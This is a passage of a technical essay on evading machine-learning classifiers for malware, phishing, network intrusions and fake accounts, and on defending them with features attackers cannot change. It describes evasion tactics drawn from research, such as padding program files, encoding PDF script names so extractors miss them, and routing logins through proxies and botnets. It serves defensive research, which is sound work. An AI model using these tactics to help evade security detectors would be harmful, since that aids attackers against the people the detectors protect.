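# Relying on features an attacker cannot change: whether it protects a classifier from evasion, and how to check it

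## Evasion and the case for features an attacker cannot change

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input. Security companies use classifiers to detect malicious files, and mail services, social networks and network operators use them to detect spam, fake accounts and intrusions. Attackers have a reason to keep changing their inputs until the classifier lets them through. Evasion means altering an input so that a trained classifier gives it the wrong label, usually "harmless".

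One proposed defence is to make the label depend on properties of the input that the attacker cannot change. The argument for this is short, but the defence works only if its assumptions hold, which is harder to ensure.

### From a file to a label

Most file classifiers work on measurements, called features, that other software takes from the file first. Examples are the size in bytes, the number of sections (the blocks that make up a Windows program, such as its code and its data), and whether the text contains a web address. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes each Windows program by 2,568 such numbers. The classifier learns from files with known labels how to combine the numbers into a single score. A higher score means a more suspicious file.

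The classifier flags every file that scores at or above the threshold. A lower threshold catches more malware but also raises more false alarms, so designers usually choose an acceptable false alarm rate and set the threshold to match. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless files, Joyce and colleagues' classifier, a large collection of decision trees, caught 94.48% of the malicious ones. Its AUC, which summarizes detection across all thresholds (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), was above 0.99.

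These numbers describe ordinary malware. The same team also gathered 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on the scanning service VirusTotal detected at first, and their classifiers did much worse on these. That result is worrying, but it does not show that anyone altered the files to evade a classifier. Testing for evasion requires attacking the classifier on purpose.

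### Changing the file and changing the numbers

Researchers simulate evasion in two ways. In a realizable attack, they alter the real object, such as a malicious PDF, and check that it still does harm. In a feature-space attack, they directly edit the numbers that the classifier receives. The second method is far more convenient, but Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) explain what can go wrong with it in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. Adding an object to a PDF makes the file larger, but a feature-space attack can add the object and shrink the file size in the same step. The result may not match any PDF that someone could build. Feature-space attacks also tend to penalise large changes, but the size of a change is a poor measure of what the attacker cares about. Inserting thousands of instructions that do nothing leaves the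 attack working, while deleting one JavaScript tag may disable it.

Evasion is difficult because the step from file to features usually cannot be reversed. Even if an attacker knows which feature values would get past the classifier, there is no general method for building a file that produces them, and an edit aimed at one feature tends to change others as well. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call these others side-effect features in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. The team still produced altered Android apps that evaded a leading detector and a hardened version of it, in a few minutes per app on average.

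Realizable attacks still work well against many detectors. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 detectors of Windows malware with attacks that overwrote an obsolete header, inserted bytes before the first section or added data taken from harmless programs. It scored each detector from 0 to 1 by how much altered malware it still caught as the number of changed bytes grew. MalConv, a neural network that works on raw bytes, was almost perfect on unaltered files but scored 0.18 under attack. A set of decision trees that used hand-designed features was equally accurate on unaltered files and scored 0.80 under attack, the highest of the 30. Accuracy on unaltered files is evidently a poor guide to how well a detector withstands attack. The choice of features seems to matter a good deal, although these attacks only added or overwrote content, and a wider range of changes could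 lower the 0.80 score.

### The attacker's problem

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated evasion as a problem of cost. The attacker starts with a malicious input x. Each change to a feature has a price, and W(x, x′), the cost of turning x into x′, is the sum of those prices. If C(x′) is the label that the classifier gives to x′, the attacker's problem is to

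minimise W(x, x′) subject to C(x′) = "harmless".

The attacker then goes ahead only if the gain from getting through is larger than this minimum. A spammer will not edit a message so heavily that it no longer sells anything.

Dalvi and colleagues used the example of a spam filter that adds up a contribution from every word, positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of legitimate mail. The attacker looks for the easiest set of edits that brings the total below the threshold. In a collection of 2,893 messages, 481 of them spam, the filter missed 94 spam messages when the spammer made no edits. It missed all 481 once the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message. The researchers then built a filter that anticipated these edits, and it missed only 93. But they had to assume that they knew how hard each edit was for the spammer and that the spammer would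 follow the predicted strategy.

In that set-up the attacker also knows the classifier completely. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped this assumption. Their attacker can only submit trial inputs and observe the labels. The attacker has an ideal input in mind, such as the most persuasive version of an advertisement, and pays for every departure from it:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ*|

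Here xᵢ* is the value of feature i in the ideal input and aᵢ is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. The costs can differ between features, since removing the product's name from an advertisement hurts the spammer more than removing most other words. The minimal adversarial cost is the smallest a(x) among all inputs that the classifier labels harmless.

A linear classifier scores an input by a weighted sum of its features. If the features vary continuously, the attacker's best strategy is to change only the feature with the most weight relative to the difficulty of changing it. Lowd and Meek proved that, with a manageable number of trials, an attacker can get as close as desired to the least difficult change that evades the classifier. If the features are yes-or-no and equally difficult to change, the attacker can evade the classifier with at most twice the minimum number of changes.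 Rubinstein and Huang (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the theory beyond linear classifiers and showed that the attacker does not need to reconstruct the classifier's decision boundary. Keeping a classifier secret is therefore weak protection if attackers can test inputs against it.

Making changes harder for the attacker is a more promising approach, and the extreme case is a change the attacker cannot make. Dalvi and colleagues already considered a version of their game in which every change either costs one unit or is impossible, and they gave the impossible changes infinite cost. In their terms, if an attacker cannot change a feature, every change to it has infinite cost.

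### The invariance argument

A threat model is a description of what the attacker knows, wants and can change. A feature is non-manipulable under a threat model if the attacker cannot change it and still achieve the goal. Any other feature is manipulable. Tong and colleagues call a feature conserved if changing it alone would break the malicious function. An example is the entry that makes a PDF run a script when it opens. An attacker can delete the entry, but the script may then never run.

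Let u be the list of an input's non-manipulable features, v the list of its manipulable ones, and f(u, v) the score. Suppose the score depends only on u, so that f(u, v) = g(u) for some function g. The attacker can change only v, so the score remains g(u) and the label stays the same.

This does not depend on the type of model or the size of the change. Many provable defences assume a small change, which makes sense for a picture that has to look right to a person. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious program, so the attacker can alter as many of them as necessary. They call a detector robust if no transformation available to the attacker can lower a program's score from at or above the threshold to below it. They give two ways to meet that definition, one of which is to use only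 features that are hard to modify, with any classifier on top.

They then dismiss it for malware, arguing that an attacker can alter almost any feature of a program file at least in part, for instance by padding the file with useless sections. They turn instead to features that the attacker can change in only one direction. Their objection is serious where the attacker writes the whole object, but weaker where some of the features come from records that other people keep.

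The argument guarantees that the label will not change, whether or not it is correct. If g misses a malicious file, the attacker does not need to alter it. A designer who discards every manipulable feature also loses whatever those features reveal about careless attackers. In practice, most classifiers will use both kinds of feature.

### When the classifier relies on the feature only in part

With both kinds in play, the quantity to compute is the lowest score that the attacker can reach:

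m(x) = the minimum of f(u, v′) over every v′ that the attacker can produce.

The attacker fails exactly when m(x), the lowest score they can reach, is at or above the threshold, because the classifier then flags every version of the input they can produce. Pierazzi and colleagues define a feature-space attack as a constrained minimisation of this kind, and the fixed features enter as constraints. The condition assumes that the attacker finds the best change and is willing to put in the effort it requires, but a real attacker may give up earlier.

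Suppose a classifier scores each input as 3a + b + c, where a, b and c are its features, and flags it if the score is 2.5 or more. The attacker cannot change a, but can set b and c to 0 or 1. A malicious item with all three features equal to 1 scores 5. If the attacker sets b and c to 0, the score drops to 3, so the classifier still flags the item. The table shows two variations.

| Weights of a, b, c | Threshold | Score at the start | Share supplied by a | Lowest reachable score | Result |
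|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 60% | 3 | Caught |
| 1, 2, 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 20% | 1 | Escapes |
| 3, 1, 1 | 3.5 | 5 | 60% | 3 | Escapes |

With weights of 1, 2 and 2, the classifier relies mostly on features the attacker controls, and the item escapes. But it also escapes under the original weights if the threshold rises to 3.5, even though a still supplies 60% of the score. Whether the item escapes depends on the margin between the lowest score the attacker can reach and the threshold, which the fixed feature's share of the score does not determine by itself. Lowering the threshold to restore that margin can flag harmless inputs too. With weights of 1, 2 and 2, a threshold of 1 would catch the item, but it would also flag every harmless input in which b or c equals 1.

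The version that works has weights of 3, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 2.5. Every input with a = 1 scores at least 3 and every input with a = 0 scores at most 2, so the label always equals a, whatever b and c are. More generally, if an attacker can set the manipulable features to any values, the lowest score they can reach depends only on u. Either the classifier flags every input with that u, or the attacker can evade it. Manipulable features therefore help only against attackers who do not bother to change them or are limited in how they can change them.

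Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, calculated the lowest-cost evasion on a standard benchmark of 11,055 real websites with 30 features each. They assigned a cost of one or two units to changes that a phisher can make within days, such as editing links, and four or eight to changes to things like the domain's age or traffic. All four of their classifiers had an AUC of at least 0.979, but the median cost of evasion was 2 for each, and more than 80% of the edits were to three low-cost features.

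They then kept only eight features, mostly ones with a high cost to change, and assigned an infinite cost to any change that would make an infrastructure feature look fully legitimate. With the three models that combine many decision trees, between 17% and 19% of the detected phishing sites could not evade detection within the attacker's budget. The rest could, at the same median cost of 2 as before. Nearly all of these evasions used one feature, the state of the site's security certificate, which a phisher can improve by obtaining a free certificate. The smaller feature set also reduced accuracy, from 96.5% to 90.4% for the best model.

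Even the 17–19% is probably too high. The simulated attacker edited feature values rather than actual websites, and could only remove suspicious signs. Allagan and colleagues expect the protected share to shrink or disappear against an attacker who can also add reassuring signs.

### Three assumptions

The defence works only if the attacker cannot change the feature, which can be true of one attacker and false of another. Gimenez and colleagues note that removing a program's static imports, its built-in list of outside functions, requires the source code. The malware's developer has the source code, but someone who rents the malware may not.

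For a fixed feature to protect the classifier, the attacker must also be unable to change any other feature that carries the same signal. If a feature the attacker controls correlates with the fixed one in the training data, the model can learn from either, and the attacker will change the one they control. An attacker may also find a way to reach the same goal without involving the monitored feature.

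Finally, the model must rely on the feature. Reliance is how much the output depends on a feature, which is different from how well the feature predicts the label in the data. Even when a fixed feature is among the inputs, training may not give it enough weight to keep the score above the threshold. In the phishing experiment, logistic regression, a linear classifier, had the same eight features and the same forbidden changes as the tree-based models, but it protected none of the sites.

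## Working out which features the attacker can change

A designer who wants a classifier to rely on features an attacker cannot change first has to identify them. Some features are easy to judge. For example, a spammer writes the spam and so can change its wording. Many are harder, because a feature may depend partly on the attacker and partly on someone else, or because nobody has yet had a reason to change it. The designer can settle more of these cases by trying out changes on real inputs than by reasoning about each feature.

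### From a threat model to a list

The designer starts from the threat model and lists the edits the attacker could make to the real object. For a Windows program, these might include appending bytes, adding a section, compressing the file, and recompiling it from altered source code. The designer then applies each edit to a sample of real malicious inputs, checks that the results still do harm, extracts the features before and after, and records every feature that changed.

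Starting from edits is safer than asking of each feature whether an attacker could change it, because going feature by feature makes it easy to overlook an edit's side effects. The record for each feature should list which edits change it, in which direction, and how difficult they are. A feature that no edit changed is only a candidate for the non-manipulable list, because the test covers only the edits that somebody thought of.

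The features an attacker can change can differ between two attackers on the same system. *Facebook Immune System*, by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes the software that protected Facebook's users in 2011. A phisher who has stolen a password tends to log in from an unfamiliar IP address (the number that identifies a machine's connection to the internet), and disguising this takes some work. Malware on the victim's own computer already acts from the victim's usual address, so the IP address helps to detect the phisher but not the malware.

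### Changeable at a price

Attackers can change most features at some price, so in practice the designer is often ranking features by how expensive they are to change.

Early phishers on Facebook sent messages with predictable subject lines from stolen accounts to hundreds of the owners' friends. When Facebook filtered the text, the phishers inserted punctuation, HTML tags and images, which took very little effort. Facebook then added features based on IP addresses, and the phishers needed botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and proxies around the world to continue. Stein and colleagues at Facebook wanted each adaptation to take longer and cost more, until the attack was no longer profitable. They did not expect any feature to stop attackers for good.

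Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, put dollar prices on the features of fraud detectors. Their attacker goes ahead with an altered input x′ only if

g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ,

where g is what the attacker gains from getting through, c is the cost of turning x into x′, and τ is the smallest profit worth having. The table shows some of their prices.

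| Task | Feature | Estimated cost of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Type of device | $0.10 |
| Card payments | Email domain | $0.20 |
| Card payments | Type of payment card | $20 |
| Loan applications | Phone details | $10 |
| Loan applications | Car ownership | $100 |
| Loan applications | Level of education | $1,000 |

At these prices, a fraudster who stands to gain $15 will not change the type of card, but one who stands to gain $2,000 can easily afford to. Card type is therefore effectively fixed for small frauds but not for large ones.

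Their treatment of credit scores is instructive, because an outside agency calculates the score and the applicant seems to have no control over it. But an applicant can pay someone with an excellent rating to share a credit account. Kireev and colleagues assume that each such payment moves a score x halfway to the maximum of 1:

x′ = (x + 1) / 2

Raising a score from x to x′ takes n = log₂((1 − x) / (1 − x′)) payments. One payment raises a score from 0.5 to 0.75, and three raise it to about 0.94. At an assumed price of $10,000 per payment, three payments total $30,000, which might be worth it for a large enough loan.

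The prices for cards and phone numbers come from underground markets, but the $1,000 and $10,000 figures are made up for the example. The designer needs only a lower bound, because a classifier that withstands attackers with these costs also withstands anyone who has to pay more. When a price is uncertain, it is therefore safer to guess low.

The price can also depend on the direction of the change. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023) uses a cost model for fraudulent bank account applications in which switching from a paid email address to a free one costs $0.10 and switching the other way costs $10. Another feature counts the email addresses an applicant has used on a device. Raising the count costs $0.10, and lowering it is supposed to be impossible. That is reasonable if the applicant keeps the same device, but a different device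 would presumably have a different count.

### Finding conserved features in PDF malware

Tong and colleagues automated the sorting for malicious PDFs. A PDF contains objects that refer to one another, and the references form a tree. The classifier SL2013 has 6,087 yes-or-no features, each of which records whether a file contains an object at a particular place in the tree. A path such as /OpenAction/JS, for example, leads to a script that runs when someone opens the document. The procedure looks for paths that the malware needs:

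1. **Delete.** Remove the object at one path from a malicious file, rebuild the file and open it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that monitors behaviour. If the sandbox still detects malware, the file did not need that object and the path is not conserved. Otherwise the path becomes a candidate. Repeat this for every path in the file.
2. **Record dependencies.** Removing one object can cut off others further down the tree. For each path, note which other features drop from 1 to 0 when its object goes.
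3. **Replace.** Put an object from a harmless PDF in the place of each candidate and run the file again. If it still works as malware, take the path off the list of candidates. The paths that remain are the conserved features of that file.
4. **Merge.** Pool the conserved features of all the files. Some paths will be conserved in one file and not in another. Drop a path, along with everything that depends on it, if the number of files in which it was not conserved is at least three times the number in which it was.

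The third step seems stricter than the definition of a conserved feature requires. If a file needs an object at a certain path, but any object will do, the attacker cannot leave that path empty. The feature therefore stays at 1, but the procedure still discards it.

The factor of 3 in the last step is lenient by comparison. A path stays on the list if it is conserved in more than a quarter of the files that contain it. For example, a path that is conserved in 10 files stays if it is not conserved in 29 others, but is removed if that number reaches 30. Tong and colleagues chose a factor above 1 because they preferred to keep paths that matter to at least some malware. But an attacker whose file does not need the path can delete it freely. The merged list therefore contains features that are often conserved, which is a weaker property than being non-manipulable.

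Eight of SL2013's features were conserved. Four involve JavaScript, and the others are more general paths, such as /OpenAction and /Pages. The team then used this result to find the conserved features of two other classifiers. Hidost, a successor to SL2013, merges paths with similar meanings, so the team applied its merging rules to the eight paths and got seven conserved features out of 961. The third classifier, a version of PDFRate with yes-or-no features, relies mostly on metadata and keywords. For this one, the team deleted each file's conserved paths one at a time, noted which of PDFRate's features dropped to 0, and merged the results as before. Four of the 135 features were conserved, including those for JavaScript keywords and for pages.

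If an edited file still does harm but the sandbox misses it, the method wrongly treats the path as conserved. The team reduced this risk by using malware that the sandbox reliably recognised. A more awkward problem is that an attacker can sometimes change a feature even when the part of the document it comes from is conserved. The PDF format allows a name such as /JavaScript to be spelled in numerical character codes. The script still runs, but the software that extracted PDFRate's features did not recognise the coded spelling and reported the keyword as missing. Deleting and replacing objects could not have revealed this, because neither edit changes how a name is spelled.

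The procedure also requires features that are either present or absent. Tong and colleagues left open what "conserved" should mean for a continuous quantity such as file size. They suggest that the idea also applies to other problems with such features, such as whether a spam email contains a link or an attachment, or whether an attack on a website's database contains particular commands.

### Why predictive features are a different set

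Running thousands of files through a sandbox is slow, so it would be convenient if an ordinary statistical method found the same features. Tong and colleagues tested sparse regularization, a common way of reducing a model to its most useful features. For a linear classifier with weights wᵢ, training minimises

Σ |wᵢ| + C × (error on the training data).

The first term penalises every weight that is not zero. When C is small, this penalty dominates, so most weights become exactly zero and the classifier ignores the corresponding features. The team first lowered C until the number of remaining features equalled the number of conserved ones, then adjusted it until the classifier kept all the conserved features.

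| Classifier | Features | Conserved features | Conserved features recovered at equal size | Features kept when all are recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087 | 8 | 3 | 510 |
| Hidost | 961 | 7 | 3 | 154 |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no version | 135 | 4 | 1 | 83 |

Recovering PDFRate's four conserved features meant keeping more than 60% of all its features, which is hardly a selection.

This is because the method favors features that separate the malicious files in the training data from the harmless ones. Many such differences come from what Tong and colleagues call attackers' "laziness". For example, whether a PDF names an author is a good clue to malware, but an attacker can easily fill in a name. Conversely, a path such as /Pages can occur in both harmless and malicious files, so it does little to tell them apart, but removing it may stop the malware from working.

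More data of the same kind would not help, because files collected before anyone tried to evade the classifier don't show what else attackers could have done. A designer has to test separately whether a feature predicts the label and whether the attacker can change it.

### Network traffic, where the victim supplies half the data

An attacker writes the whole of a PDF, but network traffic has at least two parties. Many intrusion detectors work on flows, which summarize single connections by their duration, the number of packets sent each way, and the size and spacing of those packets. The attacker sets the size and timing of outgoing packets, but the server composes the replies.

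Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, uses the rule that attackers control what their own machine sends and when, but not how the victim answers or how the networking software structures the exchange. By this rule, 42 of the 82 features are controllable, including the count, size and timing of outgoing packets, the duration of the flow, and totals such as bytes per second. Zaro held the other 40 fixed: statistics on the replies, counts of TCP flags (markers that open, close or manage a connection), the protocol, the initial window sizes (how much data each side will accept at first), the ratio of download to upload, and the minimum segment size of outgoing traffic.

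The attacker can probably change some of the 40 features, because a server's replies depend on the requests it receives. An attacker who asks a web server for a longer page gets a larger reply, and one who sends requests more slowly gets replies more slowly. How much control the attacker has depends on the attack. Someone flooding a website can choose which pages to request, while someone guessing passwords will mostly get the same short refusal.

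Other entries on the fixed list depend directly on the attacker. The ratio of download to upload changes whenever the attacker sends more packets. Some of the TCP flags are on the attacker's packets, and one of the two initial window sizes is a setting on the attacker's own machine. The server's initial window is a much better candidate for a feature the attacker cannot change. But in botnet traffic the attacker can change that too, because the attacker controls both the infected computer and the server it talks to.

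Zaro discusses the opposite error. Some of the 42 features treated as controllable, such as bytes per second, depend partly on the victim's replies, so the simulated attacker has somewhat more freedom than a real one. This is the safer error because it makes the test harder for the detector, whereas holding a feature fixed when the attacker can influence it makes the test easier. Holding such features fixed could affect the study's results. Zaro suspects, but has not checked, that the tree-based detectors withstood attack because they rely on features the attacker was not allowed to change.

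A graded score can represent indirect control better than a yes-or-no list. elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks*, rate each feature from 0 (extremely hard to change) to 1 (changeable) by multiplying five factors and taking the fifth root:

PS = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅)^(1/5)

- p₁ is 0 for protocols, addresses, port numbers and similar fields that the connection needs in order to work, and 1 for everything else.
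- p₂ reflects how many values the feature can take. It rises from 0.5 for two values to 1 for 255 or more, and is 0 if the feature never varies.
- p₃ is 0.5 + 0.5/2ᵏ, where k is the number of other features that correlate strongly with this one. The idea is that an attacker cannot easily push linked features in opposite directions.
- p₄ covers access. It is 1 for features of the attacker's own packets, and also for a reply feature that correlates strongly with one outgoing feature. It is 0.5 for a reply feature that correlates with several outgoing features, and 0 for one that correlates with none.
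- p₅ is 0.5 for means, standard deviations and other features that require changing the whole flow, and 1 otherwise.

If the average size of a reply packet had many possible values and correlated strongly with three features, all outgoing, its factors would be 1, 1, 0.5625, 0.5 and 0.5, and its score would be 0.68. elShehaby and Matrawy's cut-off for "high" is 0.87, the score of a feature with one factor of 0.5 and the rest at 1. Only a score of 0 counts as "low", so this feature would be medium.

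The scores are only as reliable as the judgements behind the factors, and the first factor is questionable. Altering the source address inside a packet breaks the connection, because the replies go elsewhere. But Facebook's attackers changed the address visible to the site by connecting through other machines, and their connections still worked.

Researchers disagree about which features an attacker can change. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, hold only six categorical features fixed, such as the protocol and the type of DNS query (a request to look up an internet address). They let every other feature change, including the number of bytes in the replies.

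| Sorting | Features | Changeable | In between | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaro | 82 | 42 | none | 40 |
| elShehaby and Matrawy, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 data | 88 | 31 | 19 | 38 |
| elShehaby and Matrawy, UNSW-NB15 data | 47 | 18 | 4 | 25 |
| Atif and Ali | 29 | 23 | none | 6 |

The proportions are not strictly comparable because the feature sets differ. Still, Zaro treats the size of a server's reply as fixed, while Atif and Ali treat it as freely adjustable. An attacker can probably change it to some extent, but not freely. None of these studies tested this by sending altered requests to a real server and measuring the replies, although that would be feasible for many attacks.

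### Common errors

An attacker may be able to change a feature even if it rarely changes. The access factor in elShehaby and Matrawy's score can be misleading here. It is 0 for a reply feature that does not correlate with anything outgoing in the recorded traffic, but the recordings may not include anyone trying to steer the replies. A feature with few possible values may also be easy to change. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) lists flags and the protocol field among the hard cases partly because they are yes-or-no or take only a few values. The attacker cannot change such a feature slightly, but does not need to if one edit flips it.

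Designers can misclassify derived features in two ways. Bytes per second, for example, is total bytes divided by duration. An attacker can change it only by changing a flow's bytes or duration, so a designer may wrongly list it as fixed. The designer may instead list it as changeable on its own, and a simulated attack will then produce flows that cannot exist. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) note that packet counts similarly limit how many bytes a flow can contain, and argue that tests should separate the features an attacker controls from those that follow from others.

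The second problem is common. Zaro checked eight such arithmetic relations, and all of them held in every unaltered flow. After the simulated attacks, the relations that involved a changed feature failed, on average, in between 74% and 93% of the altered flows. The remedy is to label derived features and recalculate them after every edit. When Zaro did so, detection rates changed little, but the result may differ for another detector.

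Finally, lists of features the attacker cannot change go out of date. Facebook's earlier phishing classifiers relied heavily on IP addresses and on the distance between one login and the next. According to Stein and colleagues, attackers responded by logging in through proxies and botnets. This made it routine for them to change features that had once been hard to change.

It helps to record a date and an estimated cost for each feature, along with the edits that failed to change it. The designer can then repeat those edits when the feature extractor changes or a new tool appears on the market. A supposedly fixed feature that starts to vary among newly caught attacks is worth retesting right away.

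## Using signals that other people produce

Someone who writes a malicious program controls nearly everything a classifier can measure about it, but someone who runs a fake account on a social network controls less, because other people decide whether to accept its friend requests, answer its messages or report it. A classifier can rely on those decisions. *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025) gives the usual argument for this approach, which is that an account can send a friend request to anyone, but the link forms only if the other person accepts.

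The argument is weaker on networks where anyone can follow anyone, because an attacker can create outgoing links without permission. Even where both sides must agree, permission may be easy to get. *Íntegro*, by Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues, studied 8,888 Facebook users who had received a friend request from a fake account posing as a stranger, and found that 32.4% had accepted. It also cites a black-market price of $26 or less for connecting fake accounts to 1,000 users.

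### Predicting who will befriend a fake

Boshmaf and colleagues built Íntegro to predict which real users will accept friend requests from fake accounts. They call these users victims. Attackers do not control what victims do on their own accounts, so a classifier that looks for likely victims should be harder to fool than one that looks for fakes. It is also harder to corrupt over time. If a company keeps retraining a fake-account classifier on recent activity, attackers can introduce abuse slowly until the classifier stops flagging it. A victim classifier learns only from real accounts, which attackers would have to hijack to influence its training.

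The classifier uses simple features, such as a user's number of friends and photos, to estimate the probability p(i) that user i is a victim. A link between two users who are both below 0.5 has a weight of 1. Any other link has the weight

w(i, j) = min{1, 2 × (1 − max(p(i), p(j)))}.

A link to someone with a probability of 0.75 therefore has a weight of 0.5, and a link to someone with a probability of 0.95 has a weight of 0.1.

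Staff then choose some accounts that they have checked and know to be real. Íntegro divides a fixed amount of trust among these accounts and spreads it through the network in rounds. In each round, every account passes its trust to its neighbours in proportion to the weights of the links:

Tₖ(i) = Σⱼ Tₖ₋₁(j) × w(i, j) / deg(j).

Here Tₖ(i) is the trust at account i after k rounds, the sum covers i's neighbours, and deg(j) is the total weight of j's links. An account whose links have a total weight below 1 keeps part of its trust. Up to a constant factor, Tₖ(i) is the probability that a random walk of k steps from a trusted account ends at i. The process stops after about log₂ n rounds for n accounts, or about 20 rounds for a million accounts. Íntegro then divides each account's trust by deg(i) and sorts the accounts by the result, so that accounts do not rank highly just for having many links.

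Stopping the process early is essential. Boshmaf and colleagues give an example with five real accounts and four fakes, where the fakes connect to the real accounts only through three links to one victim. The victim has a probability of 0.95, so the three links have a total weight of 0.3 instead of 3. With 1,000 units of trust and four rounds, the other real accounts score between 105 and 117, the victim scores 46, and the fakes score between 3 and 5. After more than 50 rounds, the fakes collect at least as much trust as the real accounts.

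The team proved that the number of fakes ranking as high as real accounts grows no faster than W × log n, where W is the total weight of the links between fakes and victims. Every extra link helps the attacker, but less so if the classifier has identified the victim. The proof assumes that attackers choose victims at random and that trust spreads quickly among real accounts. An attacker who looks for people the classifier rates as unlikely victims breaks the first assumption, and links to those people keep their full weight.

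There would be plenty of them, because the classifier is fairly weak, with an AUC of 0.70 on Facebook data and 0.76 on data from the Spanish network Tuenti. Its predictions still improved the ranking a good deal. In simulations on samples of Facebook's network, Íntegro's AUC stayed above 0.92 as fakes made more links to real people. The AUC fell to about 0.7 for SybilRank, an earlier system that spreads trust in the same way but gives every link the same weight. The fakes targeted people with whom they had friends in common in one simulation and random people in the other, but they did not try to avoid the predicted victims in either.

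Both systems did poorly when the fakes befriended the trusted accounts or people close to them. Íntegro did slightly worse than SybilRank in these cases because its low weights also slowed trust flowing back from the fakes to the real accounts. Choosing many trusted accounts at random makes them harder to guess, but the defence still depends partly on keeping the list secret.

### The deployment at Tuenti

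Tuenti had about 15 million active users and already used SybilRank. In February 2014, Boshmaf and colleagues ran both systems on a snapshot of several million accounts. Tuenti's analysts then inspected 100 randomly chosen accounts from each group of 20,000, starting at the bottom of each ranking.

In Íntegro's lowest-ranked group, 95% of the accounts were fake, compared with 43% in SybilRank's. Only 5% of the accounts that analysts inspected after user complaints were fake. With a sample of 100, the 95% figure has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap. SybilRank ranked some fakes much higher, and these tended to have unusually many friends, up to 539. Íntegro ranked such accounts lower because its classifier had identified most of their victims.

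This is good evidence that Íntegro found fakes that existed at the time. It does not show what share of all fakes it found, since nobody could label the whole network, or how attackers would have responded once Tuenti began acting on the rankings.

The team also left out accounts less than 30 days old, because new users have few friends and would have ranked low whether or not they were real. An attacker who abandons each fake within 30 days would therefore escape the ranking. This problem is hard to avoid with signals from other people, who need time to produce them.

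### Describing an account by its neighbours

*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes DEC, a system that Facebook had by then used for more than two years. To classify an account, DEC summarizes the accounts and other items linked to it, which the user has less control over. For example, a user controls how many friend requests they send, but not how many their friends send.

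The links can lead to friends, groups, photos, devices or IP addresses. For a numerical property, such as the age of a friend's account, DEC calculates the minimum, maximum, mean, variance, and 25th and 75th percentiles. For a category, such as home country, it records measures such as the number of different values and the share of the most common one. It also follows links a second step, such as to friends of friends. This produces more than 20,000 features. To limit computation, DEC uses at most 50 neighbours for each feature and draws a new random sample whenever it reclassifies the account.

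DEC ignores the account's own features. In an earlier experiment, a spam detector came to depend mainly on whether an account posted web links. It wrongly flagged almost everyone who posted them, and spammers could have evaded the detector by putting the address inside a picture.

However, the attacker may also control some of an account's neighbours, such as the other accounts registered from the same IP address. Features that describe those accounts help catch mass registrations, but the attacker can change these features by registering from different addresses. A designer should therefore check who controls each kind of neighbour before treating a feature as non-manipulable.

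Xu and colleagues tested DEC on 60,000 accounts that had passed Facebook's earlier checks. Human reviewers had labelled half of them abusive and half harmless. In the table, precision is the share of flagged accounts that are abusive, and recall is the share of abusive accounts that the classifier flags.

| Model | Features | Training labels | AUC | Recall at 95% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
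| Behaviour only | About 100, from the account itself | Human | 0.81 | Never reached 95% precision |
| DEC, one stage | Over 20,000, from neighbours | Automatic | 0.89 | 22% |
| DEC, two stages | Over 20,000, from neighbours | Automatic, then human | 0.90 | 50% |

The improvement over the behaviour-only model is large, but the models differed in design and training data as well as in features. The behaviour-only model used decision trees trained on 240,000 human-labelled accounts. The one-stage version of DEC was a neural network whose training data included more than 30 million accounts that user reports, automated rules and known attack patterns had marked as abusive. The two-stage version used this kind of network to condense the features into 32 numbers, then trained decision trees on those numbers using the human labels.

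Changing the training method without changing the features raised DEC's recall from 22% to 50%. The training method may therefore also account for part of DEC's advantage over the behaviour-only model. A fairer comparison would train a model on the account's own features in the same two stages, but Xu and colleagues do not report doing this.

In regular use, DEC's effect was smaller but still substantial. During one month, an average of 3.8% of active accounts were abusive. Without DEC, the share would have been an estimated 5.2%, counting the accounts that only DEC caught, so DEC removed about 27% of the abuse that Facebook's other systems had missed. The estimate assumes that none of those systems would have caught the same accounts later.

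The 27% is well below the 50% recall in the test, possibly because Facebook needed a stricter threshold. When about 5% of accounts are abusive instead of half, the same threshold produces many more false alarms for each correct detection. Precision in regular use never fell below 97%.

### What the stable month can support

Xu and colleagues suggest that attackers have difficulty adapting to DEC. Its precision and recall stayed steady throughout the month. Facebook had seen attackers adapt to earlier detection systems within hours, but had no reports of this after DEC's launch.

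These observations are encouraging because they come from a month in which DEC was in full use. According to Xu and colleagues, small trials can mislead because attackers have little reason to respond to a change that affects few of their accounts, and detection then gets worse after a wider launch.

Other explanations are still possible. Attackers may have adapted before the month began, or may have needed more than a month to adapt. Facebook also retrained DEC regularly, which could have hidden some adaptation. The recall estimate depends on reviewers recognising abusive accounts, so convincing fakes could have escaped both DEC and the reviewers. The most direct test would have been to give a team some accounts and ask it to get past DEC, but Xu and colleagues report no such test.

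### Attackers who choose or create their neighbours

The main objection to both systems is that attackers influence who an account's neighbours are. Suppose a feature is the average of some property s over an account's n neighbours:

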